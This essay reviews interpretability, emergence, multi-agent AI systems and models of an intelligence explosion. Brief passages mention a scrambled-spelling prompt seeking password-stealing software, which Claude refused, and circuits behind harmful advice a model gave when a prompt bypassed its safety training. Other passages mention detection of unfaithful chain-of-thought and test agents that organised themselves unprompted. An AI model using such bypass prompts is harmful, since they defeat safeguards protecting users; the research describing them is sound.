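The method performs worst when the important step is deciding where to look in the text, because Ameisen and colleagues take the attention patterns as given. In the Aunt Sally example, their graph shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out how the attention heads found that word, which Olsson and colleagues had explained three years before. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise showed that the model had picked out option B as correct, but not how it had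 identified 1945 as the right year.

Unusual text can also be hard to analyze. The researchers gave Claude a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. They could not trace what led to the refusal because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes.

Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended this work, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. The main obstacle is the amount of human labour required. Anthropic said in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words, and that even then the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

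In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the work of deciding what each feature does, which people had previously done themselves. Their system groups features that have similar causes and effects, and a language model writes and tests a description of each group. The system recovered understandable circuits for tasks that people had already analysed. It also found groups of features responsible for harmful advice that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gave when a prompt was designed to get round its safety training.

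Long written reasoning is still hard to trace. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to a model's written reasoning, but only to selected tokens. A modern model may write thousands of words before it answers, and nobody has traced a whole argument of that length the way Nanda traced addition.

### Whether abilities reduce to neurons

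In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík says he thinks a complete mechanistic explanation is the wrong goal. He accepts that each artificial neuron does only simple arithmetic and that nothing mysterious is involved, but he argues that a network's abilities belong to the whole network and cannot be reduced to the behaviour of individual neurons.

His argument rests on the neurons doing more than adding up their inputs. Several layers can therefore do things that no single layer could, and tiny differences can have large effects. He cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 had as much effect on the trained network as replacing all the starting weights.

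Havlík infers that there is no analytical way to derive a network's abilities from the behaviour of its individual neurons, or the neurons' behaviour from the abilities. He calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible". People can learn what abilities training will produce only by carrying it out, and he compares this to Bedau's systems, whose behaviour can be derived only by simulation. On this view, an ability is emergent whether or not it appears suddenly, so the dispute over jumps in benchmark scores does not bear on whether abilities are emergent.

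How much of this is right depends on which of the three senses of "reducible" Havlík means. He does not claim that a network is made of anything besides its parts. His universal principle of emergence requires only that the whole has properties its parts lack. Induction heads satisfy it because neither head in the pair can continue a pattern alone.

Havlík says there is no satisfactory way, "in principle and even more so in practice", to deduce what a network has learned from a detailed description of each neuron's activity. He is right if the description leaves out how the neurons are connected, but nobody could work out what time a clock will show from a list of its separate gears either. Once the description includes the connections, weights and input, anyone with enough time can calculate the output. Havlík himself says that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for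 the same input. A computer can calculate all 12,769 answers for Nanda's network, which establishes exactly what that network can do.

The comparison with Bedau counts against Havlík here, because a simulation is a long derivation and would not give the right result if the parts and their interactions left anything undecided. The experiment with the starting weight does not help him either. It shows that deducing the result of training would require extremely precise starting values, but those values still determine the result.

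Havlík's claim is most plausible as one about prediction in practice. Nobody can read the parameters of a new language model and list everything it will be able to do, but "no analytical way" is too strong. Nanda and colleagues worked from the weights and units of one network to a formula for its answers, then used the formula to say what most of the units were doing. Havlík considers both directions closed. Explanation gets harder as networks grow and their tasks become more varied, which is a reason to expect slow progress but not proof that explanation is impossible.

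He could reply that the explanation depends on a concept, "turning a pointer around a dial", that describes only the whole and not any individual unit. That is true, and it agrees with Anderson's view that each level of organisation needs its own concepts. But a new concept is not a new cause, because the units would produce the same answers if nobody had noticed the dials.

### Exact descriptions and usable explanations

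In one sense, developers already have a complete account of every model they train, because they have all its parameters and can record every multiplication and addition that leads to an answer. Neuroscientists have no comparable record for a human brain.

The record is exact but hard to use. Nanda's small network has more than 200,000 parameters, and someone who read them all would probably not notice that it was adding. The description in terms of five dials takes a few lines, and a person can use it to explain why the answers are right and why the network can do sums it wasn't trained on, and to predict what will happen if someone removes a dial. But the description is approximate. A weighted sum of the dials' scores accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and 79 of the 512 units do not closely fit the simple formulas.

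A simplified explanation of a model's output may omit something important. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful account of which parts of the input or the model produced an output. The account must predict, within a stated margin, what happens when someone intervenes, and the interventions must put the model in states that its training covered. For example, researchers often blank out words to see which ones matter. If the training data had no blanked-out words, the result may show only how the model handles unfamiliar input.

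When tracing fails, the gap is in the description of the network, not in its mechanism. An error node in one of Ameisen's graphs marks computation that the tracing did not translate into features people recognise. The original network still did the arithmetic, and a computer can repeat it.

### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues would call an ability emergent only if researchers could find new coarse-grained representations inside the network that help produce it. Nanda's network arguably meets this standard, because it replaced a table of 12,769 answers with five dials, and what it learned from 30 per cent of the sums applied to the rest.

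The evidence from language models is less clear. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves and developed an internal representation of the board. This representation looks like a compact model of the game, but another study described it as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used the representation to choose legal moves.

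Krakauer and colleagues conclude that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence is unproven. They define intelligence as using a few general ideas efficiently to solve a wide range of problems, often by analogy. A physicist who understands that gravity weakens with the square of the distance can apply the same idea to electric charge and to sound. A calculator solves particular problems very well but cannot adapt its methods to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that language models resemble an enormous collection of calculators, which does "more with more", whereas intelligence does "more with less".

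Claude adds numbers using many overlapping rules, although a child can learn addition as one procedure. This supports the view that networks learn collections of rules rather than general procedures. Induction heads are evidence against that view, because they apply one short procedure to every repeated pattern, including patterns of tokens that never appeared together in training.

Krakauer and colleagues also point to how quickly people learn from instruction. In one experiment, a sentence of explanation reorganised activity in a person's hippocampus within minutes, while monkeys needed long training to reach the same pattern. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. A prompt can immediately change what a model does without changing its parameters, which is at least similar. To match the experiment, researchers would have to show that an instruction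 produces the same internal organisation as extended training.

The most serious challenge to the verdict they published in September 2025 came in November 2026, when Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. One of their examples of intelligence was a gifted mathematician, who is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators", and the proof is the kind of work such a mathematician does. Claude could not have memorised a proof that did not yet exist, and checking possible proofs one at a time would have taken far too long. A collection of calculators would have been little help, although a joint proof does not show what Claude could have done alone.

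This result weakens the claim by Krakauer and colleagues that there is "little reason" to expect intelligence in language models. It does not settle whether the models are intelligent by their definition, which concerns how a system reaches an answer and how much effort it uses. They accept that brute force can sometimes substitute for an elegant method. Researchers would need to trace the circuits behind a long mathematical argument to find out whether Claude relied on a few general ideas, and with present methods they struggle to do this for a paragraph.

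The answer matters less for the singularity than it may seem, because Good's argument requires only that machines can design better machines. A system that designed its successors by clumsy and expensive methods could still start an intelligence explosion, as long as someone could pay for the computation.

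## Intelligence from many interacting AI agents

The machine that starts an intelligence explosion in Good's argument could be a group of AI systems that work together to design better ones, even if none of them could do it alone. Some researchers now expect superhuman intelligence to come from groups of AI agents.

An agent is typically a language model inside a simple program. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run code. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes the next command, until the task is finished. Agents can work together if one of the available commands sends a message to another agent. The idea that intelligence could emerge from many interacting agents is easier to examine than Vinge's network that might "wake up", because people know what the parts are and can record everything that passes between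 them.

### A society instead of a single mind

In March 2026, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas called the usual picture of the singularity, one enormous mind improving itself, "almost certainly wrong" in their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. All three work with a Google research team.

Their argument is mostly historical. They count several earlier "intelligence explosions" and say that none of them came from better individual brains. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on earlier knowledge. Writing, law and bureaucracy then coordinated people over longer periods than any participant could plan for. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the accounting system was, in their view, more intelligent than the scribe.

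According to Evans and colleagues, language models continue this series because they learn from the accumulated record of human communication. The next explosion would come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give each copy a subtask and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could start a group of its own. Intelligence would then grow like a city, with no single mind at the centre.

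Two of the three returned to the idea in September in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, part of Google DeepMind. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive through "societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model". According to Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, they think the collective intelligence lies in the rules, procedures and feedback that connect the agents. They also say that a well-organised group can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter, a claim that experiments can test.

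According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl thinks of superintelligence as a collective system and therefore says it has existed for thousands of years. This view has some merit, since no individual could design and build an airliner. But a society can be superintelligent without undergoing an intelligence explosion. For example, people had language for tens of thousands of years before anyone invented writing. When Evans and colleagues write that the explosion "is already here", they mean that models, people and agents are already combining in new ways, which is a much weaker claim than Good's.

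The comparison with human society may also be misleading. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly reply to the *Science* essay, the network scientist Petter Holme points out that groups can make their members stupider as well as cleverer. His example is academic science, where returns have been diminishing. He speculates that collective intelligence once outweighed collective stupidity, producing everything people now know, and that the two have since come into balance. If so, agents that learned from that knowledge would get stuck where people are stuck. Holme thinks researchers should stop arguing from human society altogether, partly because developers may soon optimise agents into something quite unlike people.

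Whether or not the analogy holds, a society of intelligent agents cannot explain where intelligence originally comes from. *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's warning in his 1986 book, *The Society of Mind*, that we must explain the mind by things without thoughts of their own, or "we'll only have gone around in a circle". Minsky's "agents" were tiny processes that needed no thought. The agents of 2026 can write software and prove theorems before they join a group, and the groups that Evans and colleagues describe include people. As with the Brussels word network, much of the intelligence is already in the parts. This does not rule out an intelligence explosion, which needs only growth, but the growth then has to come from the way the agents interact.

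### A debate inside one model

The main experimental evidence that Evans and colleagues offer concerns a single model. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Evans and Agüera y Arcas, studied reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained, by rewarding correct answers, to write out their working before they answer.

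Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models and four ordinary ones. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked their written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer, a change of viewpoint, or a disagreement ("Wait, that can't be right"). The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base model. After the researchers adjusted for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. The other pair of models differed even more.

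Gemini also divided the working into separate "voices" with their own personalities and expertise. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions. To test whether Gemini could do this reliably, the researchers gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers were close to the true number, with a correlation of 0.86. It assigned 82 per cent of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. Gemini can therefore tell real speakers apart, but it might also find several voices in the notes of one person who keeps changing their mind.

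Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation helps by strengthening one feature in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. They picked it from 32,768 features like those in Ameisen's circuit graphs. It is active on words such as "Oh!" when somebody expresses surprise or realisation, and about two thirds of its appearances are in conversation. They strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, it could combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

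Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and the working became more conversational. When the researchers pushed the feature in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent and the working became less conversational.

The intervention clearly caused the improvement, but it is less clear that the conversation did. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results against the target about six more times per puzzle, which someone working alone can also do. Kim and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth of the gain came through checking and three similar strategies, although this estimate depends on a language model's counts of each strategy. Another of their comparisons gives a stronger reason to doubt that conversation caused the gain. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only 4 points more than strengthening a random feature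 unrelated to conversation. Most of the 28-point gain therefore seems to come from something particular to expressing surprise.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the same kind of puzzle. They rewarded it for correct answers and slightly for using the right format, but not for conversation. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and questions and disagreements became more common in its written reasoning. By step 120, the reasoning seemed to contain two characters who called themselves "we". They seldom reconciled their differences, so the gain did not come from merging their views.

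Kim and colleagues also initially trained some models on examples of dialogue and others on examples of a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 steps of further training, the first group got 38 per cent of the puzzles right and the second 28 per cent. With a different model, the scores at step 150 were 40 and 18 per cent. But the first model eventually did about as well without this initial training, so the examples of dialogue helped it learn faster but weren't necessary.

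Evans and colleagues overstate these results when they say that conversation "causally accounts for" the accuracy of leading reasoning models. The causal tests used small models, mostly on one sort of puzzle, and the evidence about the large models is a statistical association. Evans and colleagues are right that nobody trained the models to hold debates, but the models had already learned from a vast amount of text in which people argue, so the rewards could strengthen an existing tendency.

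Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion. Either way, one network with one set of parameters produces it. The experiment therefore could not show what happens among separate agents, which have different information and may mislead, ignore or interrupt one another.

### Moltbook

Moltbook was a much larger but uncontrolled test. It opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site meant only for AI agents. More than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, and they were soon writing nearly 43,000 posts a day. Agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos about the end of humanity. These posts prompted Musk's remark about the early stages of the singularity, and Evans and colleagues cited the site as an "embryonic" glimpse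 of a society of agents.

People produced much of the activity on Moltbook. According to Li (2026) in *The Moltbook Illusion*, the security firm Wiz found that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts, or to posts that had never appeared on Moltbook.

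Li, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to measure the human influence from the timing of posts. Most of the agents ran on a program called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which disturbs the rhythm. Li measured the disturbance with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3.

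Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments over 14 days. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent had a coefficient below 0.5, and Li classed them as autonomous. Li classed the 54.8 per cent above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were between 0.5 and 1.

The method can misclassify agents in both directions. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and has the same chance p of posting each time, with nobody prompting it. Its coefficient is √(1 − p), which is always below 1, so Li would not wrongly call it human-influenced. But the coefficient is below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three times out of four, so the 15.3 per cent probably leaves out many independent agents. An agent that posted in bursts, because some days' discussions were more relevant to it, could have a coefficient above 1 without human help. And a person who scheduled posts at regular intervals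 would look like an autonomous agent.

Li also searched the posts for signs of human involvement, such as advertising, and found no relation between those signs and the timing. The best support for the timing method comes from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. Agents could return only after someone logged them in again. Nearly 88 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours after the site's return had irregular timing, a much higher share than usual, as one would expect if irregular agents had attentive owners.

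Li traced six of the most famous episodes, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one followed from suggestions built into the site, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. Four accounts, posting within a second of one another, wrote 32 per cent of all comments, but their share fell to 0.5 per cent after the site took action.

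On their own, the agents had hardly any back-and-forth, as almost 94 per cent of comments replied directly to a post. Agents returned one another's attention about 23 times less often than people do on social networks. When discussions did continue, the characteristics of the opening post faded by half in less than one round of replies.

Thousands of capable agents exchanging messages therefore did not become a collective intelligence, at least not in two weeks. Moltbook gave them no shared problem and no way to tell whether one post improved on another. It is a fair test of whether connecting enough agents is sufficient, but it shows little about what an organised group can do.

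### Teams with a shared task

In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a fluid obeying these equations can start at rest and, under a smooth force, reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Another AI model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

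The agents worked in groups, whose members could message one another and run code, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that they exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That averages 270 messages per agent, or three an hour, and about 48,000 tokens per message. The agents evidently did most of their work alone and reported to one another now and then.

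People played a large part in choosing the direction. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that others had solved a similar problem, and first set nearly 100 agents to work on the related Euler equations. The rumour was about Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had used a language model to help solve three closely related problems in about a month. *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that OpenAI's proof took the same broad approach as theirs, which Buckmaster said almost nobody else was using. The similarity alone doesn't show whether the agents found the approach themselves. But two people and a model got close to the same result, so OpenAI may not have needed so many agents.

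The same month, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher (Anthropic, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, November 2026). Mathematicians had known how to prove the theorem since the 1990s, so the agents' task was to write out the argument in full detail. This task suits a team because a computer can check each piece separately and reject the incorrect ones.

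Developers used to organise such teams by hand, and in 2025 OpenAI's designs for groups of agents still had a fixed hierarchy. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* explains that OpenAI's agents now arrange themselves to suit the task, but they do so because of their training. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages and encourages them to reach goals together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted them.

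Deliberate training therefore makes the agents willing to cooperate, but how they divide the work can arise among the agents themselves. In an incident that became public in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI test agents formed teams and divided up their work although nobody had told them to. Such behaviour can be dangerous and can surprise the people who trained the agents, but it is a clear candidate for weak emergence. Agents influence one another through messages and shared files, and as with a single model, a strongly emergent power would have to change the result of some agent's arithmetic.

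### What more agents add

A larger team does not always do better, even when it is well organised. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard tested this with a game in which each agent sees only part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best, according to the Croatian magazine Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* Smaller groups had too little information. Larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses, a simple case of the collective stupidity that Holme described.

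Anthropic found a less drastic limit with its model Claude Opus 5.5. Going from one agent to 10 brought the largest improvement, and adding more agents helped much less. A team of 100 did far better than teams of 10 or 30 when each team had only two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when given more time.

Brown is also cautious about the Navier–Stokes result. He said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, and that OpenAI had not run the comparison because it was so expensive. He gave most of the credit to the model itself, saying "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". This counts against the view that intelligence lies mainly in how a group is organised.

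Other evidence favors teams of agents. Researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley compared teams with single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and the teams still scored higher on certain tests. There was also one task that only a team could finish. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress along the way. Understanding AI notes that it is not yet known whether this advantage extends beyond a few examples.

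Economists use the "stepping on toes" parameter, λ, to describe how much efficiency is lost when people work in parallel. In the usual formula, N workers make progress N^λ times as fast as one. Doubling the workers halves the time if λ is 1, but saves less if λ is lower, because they get in one another's way. Toby Ord of Oxford University estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as for human teams.

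If these figures also applied to the Navier–Stokes run, 10,000 agents would have worked 100 to 630 times as fast as one, so a single agent would have needed one to six years to do what they did in 88 hours. Because of duplication and dead ends, the group would have done 16 to 100 times as much total work as the single agent. This assumes that one agent could stay on the problem for years without losing track of it. Today's models can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so a team may be able to finish something that a single agent could not.

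The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that even this many agents would produce superintelligence. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), he distinguishes between solving problems faster and solving harder ones. He accepts that extra agents help with speed, but says that on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He finds that the best available evidence on larger teams fits at best logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the team adds the same amount.

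Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume much more. Naam cites a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the research effort makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Small differences between such assumptions become enormous when the team is large:

| Effect of each doubling of the team | Output of 10,000 agents compared with one |
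|---|---|
| Multiplies output by 2.6 | About 330,000 times |
| Multiplies output by 2 | 10,000 times |
| Multiplies output by 1.62 (λ = 0.7) | About 630 times |
| Multiplies output by 1.41 (λ = 0.5) | 100 times |
| Adds 41 per cent of one agent's output | About 6.5 times |

In both of the last two rows, going from one agent to two raises output by 41 per cent, but by 10,000 agents the rows differ by a factor of 15. Naam compared the assumptions with experiments at 100 agents and found far smaller gains than the forecasts imply. When he extended the curves to a billion agents, the gap grew to several orders of magnitude.

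The shape of the curve matters because research tends to get harder. Suppose each doubling of AI's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many agents, but the next doubling takes 50 per cent more research. If λ is 0.7, the larger team works 1.62 times as fast and more than keeps up. If λ is 0.5, it works 1.41 times as fast and slowly falls behind. With logarithmic returns it falls behind much sooner, because each doubling of the team adds only a fixed amount of speed while the research required grows by half each time. Naam had already argued, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself even if AI does all the research.

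Ord's and Naam's estimates do not necessarily conflict, because Ord's λ concerns how much sooner a team finishes, whereas Naam asks whether it can solve problems that were out of reach. Naam's evidence is harder to interpret if the gains are measured by test scores, because a score cannot exceed 100 per cent and must level off near the top even if the team's ability does not. Extending any curve from 100 agents to a billion is also very uncertain. Naam says that there is less data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing up problems could change his estimate.

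The blogger and economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, wrote in his introduction that he was unsure how much the argument matters. Models are still improving impressively fast, whether or not they work in teams. Naam's argument is strongest against the idea that copies of today's models could reach superintelligence through sheer numbers, and it applies much less to teams of the better models that will follow.

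Speed may also lead to greater ability when the task is AI research. A team that runs experiments faster can bring forward the next model, which may be more intelligent, even though the speed does not make the team itself more intelligent. Brown does not expect teams of agents to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he does not rule out a factor of three.

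## Whether improvement feeds on itself

A team of agents may do something that none of its members could do alone, but that would not be enough to start a singularity. An ant colony forages far better than a single ant, but it doesn't forage better every year, because foraging doesn't improve the colony's methods. In an intelligence explosion, each new ability has to help produce the next one, and help enough to keep the gains from shrinking away. AI already helps to build better AI, but whether it helps enough depends on quantities that people have only begun to measure.

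### Proportionate gains

Chalmers supplies the missing step with his proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing others. If every system is 10 per cent more capable than its designer, capability doubles in a little over seven generations and grows a thousandfold in about 73. His case of failing returns, in which each gain is half the last, has a ceiling of about 21 per cent because

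1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

If gains shrink more slowly, capability has no such ceiling. For example, if the second gain is half the first, the third is a third of the first, the fourth is a quarter of the first, and so on, capability grows without limit but takes more than half a million generations to quadruple.

Chalmers expects returns to be more than proportionate. He argues that Alan Turing differed only modestly from an average person in design capacity, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent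 than Turing but could not have designed a computer. He also doubts that Turing's machines could design anything at all. These criticisms seem right. Better evidence would have to come from machines that do design work, which did not exist when Chalmers wrote.

The thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes to build. If each one is 10 per cent better than the last but takes 10 per cent longer, capability rises by the same amount every year, so there is no intelligence explosion.

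### A model of the loop

Economists often describe research with an equation that includes time:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is capability, R is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth rate is a proportion of current capability, as in "50 per cent a year". The exponent λ is the same "stepping on toes" parameter as for teams of agents. The exponent β describes how much harder improvement becomes as A rises, with each doubling of A dividing the growth rate from the same effort by 2^β.

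While people do the research, R depends on how many of them a company hires. The loop closes when AI does it. Suppose A stands for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as capability rises. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, it slows down. People usually express this comparison as the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. According to *The AI explosion might never happen*, software progress runs away on a fixed stock of computers if and only if r is above 1. In the earlier example of agents whose next improvement takes 50 per cent more research, β is 0.585, so r is 1.2 when λ is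 0.7 and 0.85 when λ is 0.5.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. The difference is 0.2, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 87 per cent, as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 10.4 and the one after that 9.1, and the sum of the whole endless series is

12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 93 months.

At that moment, the limit point, the equation makes capability infinite. Modest changes in the exponents give very different futures:

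| | λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| Time to grow 1,024-fold | 70 months | 120 months | 242 months |

Growth in the last column slows but never levels off. It reaches a thousandfold in 20 years, which could still leave people far behind even without a runaway. Returns would have to fall much faster than this to produce Chalmers's ceiling of 21 per cent.

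Improvements in machine intelligence might bring diminishing returns. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers a machine whose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, as might be the case if designing machines resembled playing chess. A machine at 10,000 on such a scale would gain only four times as many points a year as a machine at 10, and growth would be barely faster than linear. The post calls such returns very plausible for machine design.

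Inputs from outside can also speed up a loop with r below 1. If companies keep building computers, the number of AI researchers rises even when the software improves slowly. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.6, software eventually doubles twice for every doubling in the number of computers. This is fast, but progress then depends on chip factories and power stations.

### What would stop it

The limit point exists in the equation, but no real process reaches it. In the accelerating example, the twentieth doubling takes 26 days and the fiftieth about ten hours, but training a large model takes weeks. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can head towards a vertical line only if the time each loop takes falls rapidly towards zero. If a loop always took at least a month, each round might still multiply capability by more than the last. Growth would then be faster than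 exponential for as long as that continued, but it would have no limit point.

A shortage of computing power could slow the loop much earlier. AI systems that do research need computers both to run on and to test their ideas, because researchers usually find out whether a change to a model helps by training a model with it. If the number of these AI researchers doubles and the number of computers doesn't, each researcher can run half as many experiments. Better algorithms can get more out of the available machines, but adding machines requires mines, factories and electricity, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

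Hardware also faces limits that money cannot remove. Thorstad notes that transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Making them smaller is getting harder, quantum effects interfere, and pushing more energy through a crowded circuit overheats it. These problems limit how much calculation a chip can do, but not how well software uses the chip. Still, every algorithm must have some best possible version, and β would rise steeply as researchers approached it.

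Thorstad gives a good example of how accelerating growth levels off. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations now expects it to flatten at around 11 billion by 2100.

Growth can be limited and still be very large. The accelerating example passes a thousandfold increase at 70 months and a millionfold increase at 87, so a limit at either point would stop growth long after it had become important. If the physical limits lie far above human ability, as Chalmers thinks, they rule out the infinite singularity but still allow an intelligence explosion.

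### Thorstad's case for doubt

Thorstad argues that the sustained growth of an intelligence explosion would be so unusual that defenders of the idea need strong evidence, and that they have not provided it. He does not claim that such an explosion is physically impossible.

One model he criticises, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has intelligence growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaching infinity at 18. Bostrom calculates the rate of growth by dividing the design effort going into AI, which he calls optimisation power, by the resistance of the problem, which he calls recalcitrance. He assumes that effort rises in proportion to intelligence and that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He bases the second assumption on computer capacity, which had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. In the equation above, steady doubling under constant effort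 means that β is zero, so ideas never get harder to find.

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, took about 18 times as much research to sustain in 2014 as in 1971, according to figures that Thorstad takes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Other fields show the same pattern. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and replacing human researchers with artificial ones does not bring back the easy discoveries.

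This refutes Bostrom's assumption, but it is weak evidence against an explosion. An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings, and in those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That puts r for Moore's law at roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1. Even though ideas got harder to find, the returns would have been high enough for a runaway if transistors could have done the research themselves. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. The case for an explosion depends on how quickly returns diminish in AI research, and studies of drugs or transistors can't measure that.

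Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. He borrows an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues that a process can run no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth stays as slow, the whole speeds up only tenfold. Someone who defends the intelligence explosion has to show that AI could take over or work around every slow part, including the experiments. Thorstad has to show that AI could not do this for some important part, and he gives plausible candidates but no measurements.

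Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

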